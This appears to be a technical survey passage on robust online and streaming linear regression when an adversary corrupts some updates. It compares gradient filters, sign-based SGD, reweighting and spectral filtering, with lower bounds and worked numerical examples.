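No filter can avoid an overhead proportional to k. Van Erven and colleagues prove this with a sequence of coin tosses, which a small regression problem can reproduce. Let the only covariate equal 1, let b lie between −W and W, and let the loss be G times the absolute residual. Each response is equally likely to be far above or far below this range. Raising b by one unit then lowers the loss by G if the response is above the range and raises it by G if below.

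Before the stream starts, the adversary secretly picks a side. Among the first k responses, those on the other side are the corrupted ones. All later responses are clean. The best coefficient for the clean responses among the first k lies at the end of the range on the chosen side, where it does better than b = 0 by GW on each. About k/2 of the first k are clean, so its expected advantage is GWk/2. The learner has to choose each b before it sees the response, and nothing in the stream reveals the chosen side, so on average it does no better than b = 0. After the first k updates, the responses are pure chance and no choice of b gains anything on average. Since D = 2W, the expected robust regret is at least

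GWk/2 = DGk/4.

For D = 2, G = 1 and k = 100, this is 50, and the filter's overhead is at most 808. The linear growth is unavoidable, but a better method might reduce the constant by up to a factor of 16.

A similar construction for squared error gives a lower bound of G²k/(16μ). The first k responses are W or −W at random, and every later response equals the true β, which is also W or −W. The first k responses give no information about the sign of β, so the learner predicts badly on the clean ones among them. After that it can find β at once.

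The log n limit is much stricter than the earlier one, which allowed about √(dn) false updates in Gaussian regression before their effect matched the noise. This is because regret includes every bad prediction, while the earlier limit concerns the final estimate. For example, k false updates at the start can ruin about k predictions but hardly affect an estimate based on a million updates. A learner that only needs a good final estimate can therefore tolerate many more false updates than these regret bounds suggest.

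### The floor under a constant fraction

When the adversary corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the stream, k is about εn, and the overhead per update no longer shrinks. Van Erven and colleagues work this out for Huber contamination. The learner sets k slightly above εn to allow for chance, which for ε = 0.01, a million updates and 95% confidence means k = 10,272. It then reports the average of its successive estimates. The expected loss of this average on clean data exceeds the minimum by at most

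12DGε + a term of order DG/√n.

With these numbers, the first term is 0.12DG and the second about 0.03DG.

Some floor of order DGε is unavoidable, because two explanations can again fit the same data. Let the loss be zb, with b between −D/2 and D/2, where z is G with probability ε, −G with probability ε, and otherwise zero. The best b is D/2 if the positive values are the contamination and −D/2 if the negative ones are. Choosing b = 0 costs about DGε/2 either way. (Van Erven and colleagues put the floor at DGε, twice what their construction gives for small ε.)

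Gaussian regression has a much lower floor. The earlier attack with 1% false responses could force an error of about 0.031σ in the coefficients, which adds only 0.001σ² to the squared prediction error. This floor falls in proportion to ε², not ε. The general bound doesn't reflect this because it doesn't use the curvature of the average loss. It also assumes that clean gradients have a fixed maximum size, which they don't for Gaussian data.

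### Passing only updates that are almost certainly clean

A learner can face a constant fraction of outliers without a floor if outliers are defined as unusually large gradients. In this second setting of van Erven and colleagues, the gradients are independent draws from one distribution, and the learner knows a proportion p, such as 0.99. The outliers are the gradients whose norm exceeds G_p, the p-quantile of the gradient norms. With p = 0.99, about 1% of the gradients are outliers, however long the stream runs.

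The learner doesn't know G_p and has to estimate it from past norms. Since a single accepted outlier could be enormous, the filter uses a cautious estimate. After t updates it accepts only norms below the empirical quantile at level p − u, where

u = √(2p(1 − p)L/t) + L/(3t), with L = 2 log n.

For p = 0.99 and a million updates, the filter accepts norms up to about the 82nd percentile after 100 updates, the 98.2nd after 10,000 and the 98.9th at the end. This margin below G_p makes it very unlikely that the filter ever accepts an outlier. The filter also discards clean updates with norms between its limit and G_p, but the share of these false discards falls as the estimate improves.

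The filter adds at most

DG_p(4√(2p(1 − p)n log n) + (13/3)(log n)² + 3)

to the expected robust regret, or about 2,900DG_p in this example. The top-k filter with k = 10,000 would add up to 40,000DG. As the stream grows, the quantile filter's overhead per update goes to zero, while the top-k filter's stays near 0.04DG.

The improvement depends entirely on the gradients being independent draws that don't depend on the learner's estimate. In regression they do, because each gradient contains the current residual. Van Erven and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering on the length of the covariate vector instead. This version allows arbitrary responses when the loss has a bounded slope in the prediction, as with absolute error, or the logistic and hinge losses used in classification. But an update with an ordinary covariate and a false response counts as clean under this definition, so the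 filter doesn't protect against it.

Filtering is naturally suited to heavy-tailed covariates. In a classification example, the covariates have infinite variance, so the standard theory of SGD doesn't apply. Filtering with p = 1 − 1/√n still brings the expected loss down to the minimum, but convergence can be very slow. If the probability of a covariate above x falls as x^(−1.5), the bound on the excess loss falls as n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

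### Ranking losses instead of measuring gradients

Both of these filters make only one decision about each update. The 2026 method of Haddock and colleagues works on a stored dataset, so it can draw the same point again and make a different decision. At each step it draws m data points at random, calculates their losses at the current estimate, and keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses. It then takes an SGD step using one of these, chosen at random. With q = 1 this is ordinary SGD, and with q = 1/m it always uses the drawn point with the smallest loss. Because the method compares losses with each other, it accepts a point at every step, however poor the estimate is.

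The main theorem shows that if the clean data have no noise, so that every clean point fits the true coefficients exactly, the expected squared error shrinks by a constant factor at every step and converges to zero. Some accepted points may be corrupted, but they do limited harm. The sample contains enough clean points that some lie above the cut-off, and clean losses are small when the estimate is good. The cut-off therefore falls as the estimate improves, which reduces the largest gradient that an accepted corrupted point can have.

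For linear regression with covariates in general position, this argument requires the number of accepted points to exceed the number of corruptions by at least d, and the number of rejected points to exceed it by at least one. Together these conditions give m ≥ d + 2k + 1, one more than the number of updates needed to recover β exactly without noise. The argument also requires progress from clean steps to outweigh damage from false ones, which is a much stricter condition in practice. If all covariate vectors have the same length, the theorem's formula implies that m must exceed about 2.6dk. For d = 20 and k = 10, that is about 520 points, compared with 41 from the first two conditions. Neither figure depends on the size of the dataset.

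A second theorem covers smaller samples. If every corrupted loss exceeds every clean one, the chance of picking a corrupted point is at most exp(−2m(1 − ε − q)²). With 5% corruption and m = 100, this bound is 14% for q = 0.85 and 0.03% for q = 0.75. Lowering q reduces the risk but slows progress. The theorem leaves an error that doesn't vanish unless false gradients become small near the solution.

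In the regression experiments, Haddock and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial with four coefficients to 200 points. They added errors with a standard deviation of 10 to a random 5% or 10% of the responses, and ran 10,000 steps with m = 200 and q = 1 − ε. The filter reached a lower error than ordinary SGD, both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.3. They also varied q, with 10% to 40% of the responses corrupted and 100 trials for each setting. The best q was always close to 1 − ε. With noise, using a q somewhat away from the best value hardly changed the final loss but noticeably changed the error in the coefficients.

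These results support the method for random gross errors, but they don't test the main theorem. With m equal to the whole dataset and q = 1 − ε, the filter rejects exactly as many points as are corrupted, but the theorem requires it to reject more. The experiments also don't include an adversary that chooses false values to pass the filter.

The computation is heavy, since 10,000 steps with m = 200 take two million loss evaluations on a dataset of 200 points. In a stream, a learner could draw its m points from the newest updates and then discard them, but it would use only one of every m updates.

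### When k is unknown or wrong

The top-k filter fails abruptly if k is too small. Suppose k = 2, the clean norms are about 1, and three false gradients arrive with norms 50, 60 and 70. The filter discards the 50 and the 60. When the 70 arrives, the list becomes 50, 60, 70, so the limit is 100 and the 70 passes. Setting k too high is safer, but the overhead grows in proportion to k, and the filter always loses the first k updates.

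Clipped SGD is less sensitive to overestimates of k, the number of false gradients allowed for. In the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, k appears only in the sum log(8/δ) + k, where δ is the permitted failure probability. The main term of the excess loss grows as the square root of this sum, so allowing for k false gradients raises it as much as making δ e^k times smaller. At δ = 1%, allowing for 40 false gradients when there are only 10 raises that term by 67%.

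For estimation in general, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to do nearly as well as if ε were known. They start with any estimator that takes an assumed fraction as input and guarantees a known error whenever the true fraction is no larger. The learner runs it for a series of assumed fractions. In this made-up example, β is 2 and the true fraction is 3%:

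| Assumed fraction | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed error | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Estimate | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.60 |

The guarantees for 2% and 1% don't hold, but the learner isn't given that information. It compares each estimate with every estimate that assumes a larger fraction. An estimate passes a comparison if the distance between the two is at most the sum of their guaranteed errors. The 1% estimate fails because it is 0.45 away from the 2% estimate, and their guaranteed errors add up to only 0.09. The learner selects the 2% estimate because it has the smallest assumed fraction of those that pass every comparison.

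The error is 0.15, although the guarantee for 2% was only 0.06. Jain and colleagues prove that the error can't exceed three times the guarantee for the smallest valid fraction on the list, here 3 × 0.12 = 0.36. Every valid estimate lies within its guaranteed distance of β, so the estimate for 4% must pass, and the chosen fraction is at most 4%. The chosen estimate therefore lies within 0.12 + 0.12 of the estimate for 4%, which lies within 0.12 of β. A more elaborate rule, which picks a point consistent with as many of the guarantees as possible, reduces the factor from three to two, the lowest possible for any rule that uses only the estimates and their guarantees.

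The comparison uses only the final estimates, so it can work in one pass. The learner keeps one estimate for each assumed fraction and updates them all as the data arrive. Repeatedly halving the fraction from 50% to about 0.01% takes 14 estimates, which multiplies memory and computing time by 14 but needs hardly any extra data. But Jain and colleagues leave robust regression and gradient descent as open problems, and there are three obstacles.

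The guaranteed errors have to be explicit and reasonably tight. The constants for clipped SGD are explicit but far too large. If the starting distance from the solution, the gradient noise and the maximum curvature all equal 1, the excess loss is at most 0.5 before any data arrive. With k = 10, δ = 1% and a million updates, the theorem of Jiang and colleagues guarantees only that the excess loss is at most 1.06. Comparisons based on such loose bounds would reject almost nothing.

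The noise level σ causes a deeper problem, because the guarantee usually depends on it as well as on ε. Jain and colleagues prove that no method can adapt to both when neither is known, even for estimating a mean. Suppose 90% of the observations are 0 and 10% are 21. The 0s might be clean and the 21s corrupted, or all the observations might be clean, with a mean of 2.1. A learner that knew σ or had a good upper limit on ε could tell which explanation was possible. A cluster of large residuals in a regression stream is ambiguous in the same way.

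The method also repairs only the final estimate. Regret includes the predictions made before the learner could compare its estimates, and the theorem does not cover those. Van Erven and colleagues leave open whether a learner can avoid any dependence on k by combining filters with different limits. This is difficult because the learner must make its prediction before it can determine which filters would have accepted the update.

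*Outlier Robust Online Learning* (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2017) presents a one-pass regression method that can run without ε as an input. It computes a robust estimate from each small batch of updates, then combines these estimates with a running geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of badly corrupted batches can't move this median far. But the error bound includes a term of order 1/√(batch size) that stays the same as more batches arrive, so with batches of 1,000, a longer stream improves the guarantee only up to a point.

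Within each batch, their method removes the largest products of response and covariate and estimates a coefficient from the rest. If ε is unknown, they recommend removing half. Removing half withstands many false updates but badly distorts the estimate when the data are clean. With one standard normal covariate, β = 2 and no noise, the products are 2x², and the smaller half average only 0.29 instead of 2.

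## One-pass estimation when only the responses are corrupted

Most of the filters in the previous section need a limit on the number or share of corrupted updates. A learner doesn't need this limit if the adversary can alter only the responses and can't tailor its changes to the covariates. The learner can then use only the sign of each residual.

### Gradient descent on the absolute error

Median regression normally works on a stored dataset. Pesme and Flammarion minimize the same sum of absolute residuals with SGD, one update at a time. The step is

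new b = b + γ × sign(residual) × x,

where the sign is 1 or −1. The step size γ for update t is γ₀/√t, and the learner reports the running average of its estimates.

On the ten-update stream from the first section, with γ₀ = 0.5 and a start at b = 0, the last estimate is 2.14. If the adversary changes the third response from 3.6 to 1,000, the last estimate is still 2.14, because the prediction was 1.7 and both responses lie above it. A third response of −1,000 reverses one step, and the last estimate is 2.09. (The average over the clean stream is only 1.41, since it includes the poor early estimates. Their influence fades in a longer stream.)

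The error floor disappears here because of two assumptions beyond the limit on each update's influence, which isn't enough by itself. The covariates average zero, and each false response equals the clean one plus a shift independent of x and the noise. When b = β, the residual is the noise plus any shift, so its sign is independent of x. The average step is then the average sign times the average x, which is zero even if every shift is positive.

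A constant term is an exception because its covariate always equals 1. If 1% of the responses are shifted far upwards, the estimate of the constant term stays off by about 0.013σ however long the stream is, although the slope estimates still converge to their true values.

This adversary can't make one slope look like another, as the earlier one did, because it can't read the covariates x. Residuals at the true β therefore have the same distribution for every x, while at any other b their distribution changes with x, which enough data will reveal.

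### How many more updates it takes

The sign jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, but averaging over Gaussian covariates and noise smooths out the jump. With standard normal covariates, a clean update moves an estimate at distance r from β towards it by an average of

0.8γ × r/√(σ² + r²).

The average step toward β is a constant 0.8γ when the estimate is far away and proportional to the distance r when it is close, as with squared loss. Pesme and Flammarion use this to prove that the squared error of the estimate falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, whereas general theory for losses like the absolute loss gives only 1/√n.

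For the squared prediction error, their bound is of order

(σ²d + ‖b₀ − β‖⁴/γ₀² + γ₀²L²) / ((1 − ε)²n),

up to logarithms and terms that shrink faster. Here b₀ is the starting estimate and L is the average squared length of a covariate vector, which is d for standard normal covariates. The first term has the same dependence on d and n as least squares on clean data. The other two come from the starting error and the step size. With the best γ₀ they add up to about d‖b₀ − β‖², so the whole bound is proportional to d. That choice requires knowing how far b₀ is from β. Pesme and Flammarion report that γ₀ of about 1/L works best in practice, but the second term then grows as d². They think a better analysis would reduce the fourth power to a square and remove the third term.

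The factor 1/(1 − ε)² arises because an update with an enormous shift still causes a full-sized step, but in a direction that is random relative to β. The average pull towards β is therefore multiplied by 1 − ε, while the random part of the steps stays the same. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the pull. Smaller shifts reduce the pull less, and if every shift equals σ, the reduction is only 39% as large.

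Standard theory for averaged SGD also gives the constant for large n, π/2. Each coefficient has variance πσ²/(2(1 − ε)²n), compared with σ²/n for least squares on clean data. The table shows how many updates each method needs to match least squares on 10,000 clean updates, ignoring the starting error. The corrupted responses have enormous shifts, independent of the covariates. The first row is the ideal case in which someone has removed exactly the corrupted updates, which no learner can count on.

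| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, false updates removed | 10,000 | 10,100 | 11,100 | 20,000 |
| Clipping at 1.345σ | 10,500 | 10,900 | 15,000 | 74,700 |
| Absolute error | 15,700 | 16,000 | 19,400 | 62,800 |

For absolute error, corruption adds about 300 updates at ε = 0.01, 3,700 at 0.1 and 47,000 at 0.5. At the two lower rates, using only signs adds more updates than corruption does, and the learner would need those even on clean data. Clipping needs fewer updates at those rates, but the learner has to know σ. Pesme and Flammarion point out that no method can do better than 1/(1 − ε), the factor in the first row, and leave open whether the squared factor, 1/(1 − ε)², is necessary.

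In their simulations, positive shifts corrupted more than half of the responses, and a quarter of all responses were shifted by 1,000. The absolute-error method nearly matched least squares run without the false updates, although it made five passes over the data. Clipping did about as well when its threshold was well tuned. It converged slowly when the threshold was five times too large or too small, and the larger threshold also gave a worse estimate.

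### Steps that shrink exponentially

Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Streaming Linear and Rectified Linear Systems*, keep the sign rule but multiply the step size by a constant slightly below 1 after every update. They allow a stronger adversary. Each response is still corrupted at random with probability ε, but the adversary sees the covariates and knows β before it chooses the false value, so it can, for example, reverse the sign of the response.

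In exchange, they assume that clean responses contain no noise. Each clean residual then has the same sign as ⟨x, β − b⟩, so each clean update pulls b in the right direction. A corrupted update can at worst pull equally hard in the opposite direction, so the net pull is proportional to 1 − 2ε, which is positive for any ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, an adversary that reverses signs makes β and −β indistinguishable. If the corruption is independent of the covariates and equally likely to be positive or negative, the net pull is proportional to 1 − ε and the method works for any ε below 1.

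With a fixed step size γ, the estimate approaches β until the random part of the steps balances the pull. For covariate vectors of length 1 in random directions, this happens at a distance of about γ√d/(1.6(1 − 2ε)), or 2.9γ for d = 20 and ε = 0.01. Halving γ therefore halves the error, once the learner has had time to close the remaining distance. If the steps shrink slowly enough, the error shrinks with them. Jeong and colleagues prove that after n updates it is at most of order

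exp(−c(1 − 2ε)²n / (d log² n)),

where c is a constant, leaving out a factor in front that grows slowly. Logarithms aside, 1% corruption increases the required number of updates by 4% and 10% corruption by 56%.

Jeong and colleagues contrast this with the √(d/n) error of Pesme and Flammarion's method, but most of the difference comes from the noise assumption. With Gaussian noise, no method can beat the clean error rate, σ√(d/n), and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a slower decay could eventually do better in that case. They also say that Pesme and Flammarion's method needs shifts with a finite average size, whereas Pesme and Flammarion say they assume nothing about the size of the shifts.

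Noise also brings back an error floor against this adversary. Suppose it picks a direction u and makes every false response enormous, with the same sign as ⟨x, u⟩. Near β, noise makes the signs of clean residuals almost random, so the clean pull is weak, but the false pull stays at full strength. With standard normal covariates, the two balance at a distance of

σε/√(1 − 2ε),

which is 0.010σ at ε = 0.01 and 0.11σ at ε = 0.1. More data can't reduce this error for any method that minimizes the absolute error. (The very slow improvement that Diakonikolas and colleagues found possible when chance selects the responses needs a different method.)

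The decay rate depends on n, d and ε, so setting it requires knowing the length of the stream in advance. Setting the first step requires an upper bound on ‖β‖, because shrinking steps can cover only a limited total distance. The theorem's values for the decay rate and first step are very conservative. With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees an error of 1% of ‖β‖ with 95% confidence only after about 100 million updates.

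The method converged much faster in experiments. With 100 coefficients and 40% of the responses reversed, the error fell exponentially when the step size halved about every 23,000 updates, and much more slowly when it was proportional to 1/√t. In other runs, the method converged with 47.5% of the responses reversed, even though the steps shrank at least 700 times as fast as the theorem permits. Jeong and colleagues also corrupted 20% of the responses in a dataset of 1,599 red wines. Their method reached a loss of 0.463 on the uncorrupted data, compared with 32.1 for least squares fitted to the corrupted data and 0.422 for least squares fitted to the clean data. The false ratings were random, so this experiment did not test an adversary that can see the covariates.

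### When an adversary also picks the covariates

All these results depend on well-spread covariates. Chen and colleagues instead let an adversary choose each covariate vector after seeing everything that has happened so far. The learner predicts the response, and then, with probability ε, the adversary is allowed to falsify the response. The learner always sees the true covariates. They have length at most 1, and R is a known upper bound on ‖β‖, so every clean prediction lies between −R and R.

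Under these conditions the learner may never be able to estimate β, because the adversary can avoid some directions entirely. Chen and colleagues therefore measure clean regret, the sum over all rounds of the squared gap between the learner's prediction and ⟨x, β⟩. Unlike the robust regret of the gradient filters, clean regret also counts rounds with a false response.

Their method starts from stored updates and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. It alternates two steps until the weighted sum of squared residuals stops falling:

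1. With the weights fixed, fit the coefficients by weighted least squares.
2. With the coefficients fixed, choose the weights that make the weighted sum of squared residuals smallest, subject to limits on how much weight to remove.

One limit is that the total weight removed can be only slightly more than εn. The other, the spectral constraint, applies in every direction v:

Σ(1 − weight) × ⟨x, v⟩² ≤ ε Σ⟨x, v⟩² + a small allowance.

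Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 updates have x = (1, 0), the other 100 have x = (0, 1), and ε = 0.01. If the second coefficient is badly wrong, those 100 updates have the largest residuals. A learner with only the first limit could discard them all and never correct the coefficient. Under the spectral constraint, it can discard only about one of them, plus an allowance of order √(εn), or about 10. The true set of clean updates satisfies the constraint because corruption is random, so corrupted updates make up about a fraction ε of the data in every direction.

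The alternation may stop before it finds the best combination of weights and coefficients, but Chen and colleagues prove that any stopping point is good enough. Let E be the average squared error of the clean predictions. The weights are optimal for the current coefficients, so the remaining false updates can't have a larger total squared residual than the clean updates the learner removed. The constraint limits that total to about ε(σ² + E) per update in the dataset. The false updates also make up only a fraction ε of the data in the direction of the error, which limits their combined pull to about √(ε(σ² + E)) × √(εE). At a stopping point, their pull must balance that of the clean updates, which is about E. Solving for √E gives an error of order εσ. Gaussian noise adds a factor of √log(1/ε) because some of the clean updates removed have unusually large noise.

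The alternation works for ε below 1/3. At 1/3, the false responses could all follow a second linear model, and the alternation could settle on that model by keeping all the false updates and half the clean ones. For ε between 1/3 and 1/2, Chen and colleagues replace the alternation with an optimization method that needs more computation.

To predict online, the learner keeps one set of coefficients while it collects a batch of updates, and it refits the batch as it grows. If the refitted coefficients give similar predictions on the batch, it continues with the old ones. If not, it rules out a region of coefficients that includes the old ones and picks new ones from what remains. This happens at most about d log(Rn) times, and the clean regret is at most of order

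σ²ε² log(1/ε) n + lower-order terms.

Regret of order σ²ε²n is unavoidable. The adversary can present x = 1 in every round, which turns the problem into estimating a mean, where the error is at least of order εσ. So the first term is optimal except for the logarithm.

The lower-order terms grow as n^(5/6) or more slowly, but they are multiplied by R or R². Ignoring constants, for d = 20, ε = 0.01 and R = 10σ, they exceed the first term until n passes about 10²². The theorem therefore shows what is possible in the long run, but gives little information about streams of realistic length. The method also isn't strictly one-pass, because a batch can keep growing as long as the current coefficients predict well.

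### Positions, covariates and convex losses

Chen and colleagues show that both restrictions on the adversary are necessary, using the example from the first section with covariates of 0 and 1. Take 1,000 noiseless updates, 900 with x = 0 and 100 with x = 1, and let ε = 0.1 and β = R. The table counts the pairs (x, y) that the learner receives.

| Adversary | (0, 0) | (1, R) | (1, −R) |
|---|---|---|---|
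| None | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Chooses which responses to falsify | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Falsifies responses at random positions | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Falsifies covariates too, at random positions | 820 | 90 | 90 |

The second row looks exactly like a clean stream with β = −R. Any value the learner chooses for b is wrong by at least R in one of the two cases, so its average squared error is at least 0.1R², or εR² in general.

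In the third row, chance gives the adversary only about 10 of the updates with x = 1, and the learner can go by the majority. (The adversary also gets about 90 updates with x = 0, but changing those responses reveals nothing false about β.)

In the last row, the adversary gets the same random positions. It changes the 90 pairs with x = 0 to (1, −R) and the 10 pairs with x = 1 to (0, 0). If β were −R, the same attack with (1, R) in place of (1, −R) would give the same counts, so the learner again has an average squared error of at least εR² in one of the cases. The actual counts vary by chance, but the adversary can adjust for that.

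Even when the corrupted positions are random and the covariates are intact, the learner can't rely on minimizing a robust convex loss. Chen and colleagues prove that for every convex loss, including absolute error and Huber's loss, there is a distribution of covariates for which minimizing that loss gives an average squared error of at least order ε³Rσ. When R is much larger than σ/ε, this exceeds the reweighting method's error of ε²σ² log(1/ε).

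Their construction has a single coefficient and, for convenience, allows covariates as large as R but keeps β small. Take σ = 1, β = 0, ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000. The covariate is −1,000 in one update in 100,000 and 1 in all the others. The adversary sets a tenth of the responses at x = 1 to 1,001, which moves the minimizer of the absolute error from 0 to about 0.126. This adds only 0.016 to the squared error at x = 1, but at x = −1,000 the prediction is wrong by 126. Averaged over all updates, the rare covariate adds about 0.16 to the squared error, ten times as much as the common one.

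A miss of 126 adds 126 to the absolute error but about 15,900 to the squared error, so minimizing the absolute error gives too little weight to the rare updates, which contain the best information about β. The reweighting method relies on these updates, because the spectral constraint prevents the learner from discarding them and weighted least squares gives their misses full weight. With Gaussian covariates, extreme values are too rare to cause this problem.

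### The price on clean data

Even without corruption, clipping takes 5% more updates than least squares and absolute error takes 57% more, as the earlier table shows. The guarantee for Chen and colleagues' reweighting method depends on the ε that the learner allows for. At ε = 0, it matches the usual least-squares guarantee. If the learner allows for 1% corruption, the guaranteed error for stored data never falls below about 0.021σ, ignoring constants. With d = 20, least squares on clean data would reach that accuracy after about 43,000 updates.

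The learner can run least squares alongside the absolute-error method to check whether the latter is using extra samples unnecessarily. On 10,000 clean updates with d = 20, the two estimates typically differ by about 0.034σ. A much larger gap suggests gross corruption but doesn't show which updates are false. The weights in the reweighting method don't show this reliably either, because the theorem limits only the prediction error and allows for the removal of clean updates along with false ones.

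The learner can still work out how accurate its estimate is. For the absolute-error method with standard normal covariates, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(4nf²), where f is the density of the residuals at zero. The learner can estimate f from the share of recent residuals in a narrow band around zero, without knowing σ or ε. But it can't tell from f whether there was an attack. If the shifts are very large, f equals 0.4(1 − ε)/σ. This value is the same for a clean stream with σ = 0.333 and a stream with σ = 0.3 and 10% of the responses corrupted. To tell the two apart, the learner needs the sizes of the large residuals, which the absolute-error method doesn't use.

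## Corrupted covariates and limited memory

The sign rule and the reweighting method both assume the covariates are uncorrupted. An adversary that can rewrite whole pairs (x, y) can create corrupted updates with small residuals, and a residual check then removes clean updates or none.

### False updates with small residuals

In the ten-update stream, β = 2 and σ = 0.3. If the adversary replaces the fourth update with (200, −400), least squares on all ten updates gives a slope of −1.998. The false update's residual is only −0.47, while the clean residuals range in size from 1.6 to 12.2. A rule that discards updates with residuals larger in size than 3σ, or 0.9, would keep the false update and reject all nine clean ones.

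A streaming learner has some protection, because it calculates each pair's residual before that pair can affect the fit. With b = 2, the pair (200, −400) has a residual of −800, and the learner discards it. But an adversary that knows b can send (200, 399.2), whose residual of −0.8 passes. With a step size of 0.1, the update then changes b by 0.1 × (−0.8) × 200 = −16.

With a single covariate, the learner could reject values as large as 200. With many covariates, the adversary doesn't need such large values. Suppose there are d = 100 standard normal covariates, and let σ = 1 from here on. In 1% of the updates, every covariate equals 1 and the response is 2 too low. Each of these covariates is ordinary, as is the residual of −2, and the vector's length of 10 is typical of clean vectors. Yet these updates shift the least-squares coefficients by a distance of 0.1, which is as large as the sampling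 error from 10,000 clean updates. The shift also reduces the false residuals to about −1.

The false vectors are unusual only because they all point the same way. Their covariates sum to 100, while a clean vector's sum has a standard deviation of 10. A learner that happened to check this sum would detect them, but the adversary could have picked any other direction.

### The spectral filter

The learner can find the direction in which false updates shift the average gradient, because they also increase the variance in that direction. Suppose the shift has size s. False updates make up a fraction ε of all updates, so they must lie about s/ε from the clean average in that direction. This adds about ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) build their method on this observation in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*.

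In the example, each false gradient at the true β is −2 × (1, 1, …, 1), a vector of Euclidean length 20. Together the false gradients shift the average by 0.2 and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to almost 5. The table shows this attack and weaker versions with smaller false residuals, for 10,000 updates of which 100 are false. The last column counts the clean gradients that lie at least as far out as the false ones, in the same or the opposite direction.

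| Length of false gradients | Shift of the average | Variance along the shift | Clean gradients as far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 190 |

The spectral filter gives every gradient a weight, initially 1, and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the weighted average and covariance matrix of the gradients.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest. If it is close to what clean data would give, stop and report the average.
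3. Otherwise, reduce the weights of the gradients that lie far from the average in that direction, with the largest reductions for the most extreme.

The direction in step 2 is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and a matrix's eigenvalues are called its spectrum, hence the name.

The filter removes false gradients of length 20 almost perfectly. At length 3, the clean gradients in the same range outnumber the false ones by almost two to one, so the filter could not separate them even if it were given the direction of the attack. The attack also doesn't trigger the filter, because the variance in that direction is only 1.08, and with 10,000 gradients in 100 dimensions, chance alone raises the variance in some direction to about 1.2. The false gradients keep their full weight, but they move the average by only 0.03. More data would lower the variance that chance can produce, which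 is one reason why smaller errors need larger samples.

The final weights are a poor guide to which updates are false, because the guarantee covers only the total weight removed from false and clean points. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, prove that each round of their filter removes more weight from the false points than from the clean ones. Because the false points have little weight to lose, the clean points lose at most a share of 3ε over the whole run, where ε is the fraction of corrupted points. With 1% corruption, that is 3% of the clean weight.

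The learner fits a regression by filtering the gradients at each step of gradient descent. For standard normal covariates, clean gradients average β − b, so adding their filtered average to b would give β if the filter made no error. If the filter relies only on a limit on the clean variance, it has to allow extra variance of about the same size. Since a shift of s in the average adds variance of about s²/ε, corrupted updates can shift the average by about √ε times the gradients' standard deviation without being detected. This standard deviation shrinks as b approaches β. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.01 and a starting distance of 10, successive steps reduce the distance to 1.4, 0.22 and 0.10, where it stays.

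The learner doesn't know how far its estimate is from β, so it doesn't know how much variance to expect. The streaming algorithm therefore runs the filter for a range of assumed scales and compares the results, much as Jain and colleagues do when ε is unknown.

### Filtering without stored data

The filter as described needs the same gradients in every round. A learner with plenty of disk space but little working memory could reread them each time. It could store the filters and recalculate the weights from them, instead of storing a weight for every gradient. A simple filter consists of one direction and one cutoff, or about d numbers.

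An ordinary spectral filter may need about d rounds, since the adversary can spread its false gradients over many directions. Each round adds a filter of d numbers, so storing d of them takes d² numbers, as many as the covariance matrix. For d = 10,000, that is 100 million numbers.

The streaming algorithm avoids this by filtering many directions at once. Let B be the covariance matrix minus roughly what clean data would give. The learner multiplies a random vector by B about log d times. Each multiplication stretches the vector most in the directions with the largest excess variance, so the result is a random mixture of the suspicious directions. A few such vectors are enough to score each gradient by its distance from the average across all these directions. The number of rounds then grows only with logarithms. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula for the stored-data version gives about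 65 rounds, before a constant factor.

The learner never has to store B. To multiply a vector z by the covariance matrix, it multiplies each gradient's deviation from the average by that deviation's inner product with z, then averages the results. This requires a running total of only d numbers.

In a true stream, the learner sees each update only once, so it has no stored dataset to clean. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore treat the filter as rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. The stored filters define a weight between 0 and 1 for every possible gradient, including those that have not arrived yet, and the learner accepts each new gradient with a probability equal to its weight. The accepted gradients are independent draws from a cleaner distribution. The learner uses them to find the directions that still have too much variance, adds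 a filter for those directions, and applies the longer list of filters to the next batch. Each of the log d multiplications within a round also uses a new batch.

This works only if the batches are statistically alike. The theorem therefore assumes that the adversary chooses a single distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one, and that all updates are drawn independently from it. This adversary can remove clean probability, which Huber's can't, but it can't react to the data or control the order of arrival. An adversary that controlled the order could send only clean updates while the learner built its filters, then concentrate its false updates in a later batch. If it could corrupt 1% of a stream of a million updates, it could corrupt a fifth of a batch of 50,000.

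The mean estimator behind the method can withstand an adaptive adversary using a number of passes over the data that grows only with logarithms. In 2023, Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether any one-pass method could do so with memory growing more slowly than d².

### The price of one pass

For standard normal covariates, unit noise and a known upper bound on ‖β‖, the one-pass theorem gives an error of order √ε from about

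d²/ε

updates, with memory of about d numbers. Both figures omit logarithmic factors. The running time is about nd, again up to logarithms, which is as long as it takes to read the data.

With clean updates, the error rate √(d/n) matches the robust one-pass method's error of √ε at n = d/ε. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, reaching that error of 0.1 takes 10,000 clean updates, while the robust method needs 1,000,000, a hundred times as many. The omitted constants and logarithms would widen the gap, since each of the many rounds uses new data.

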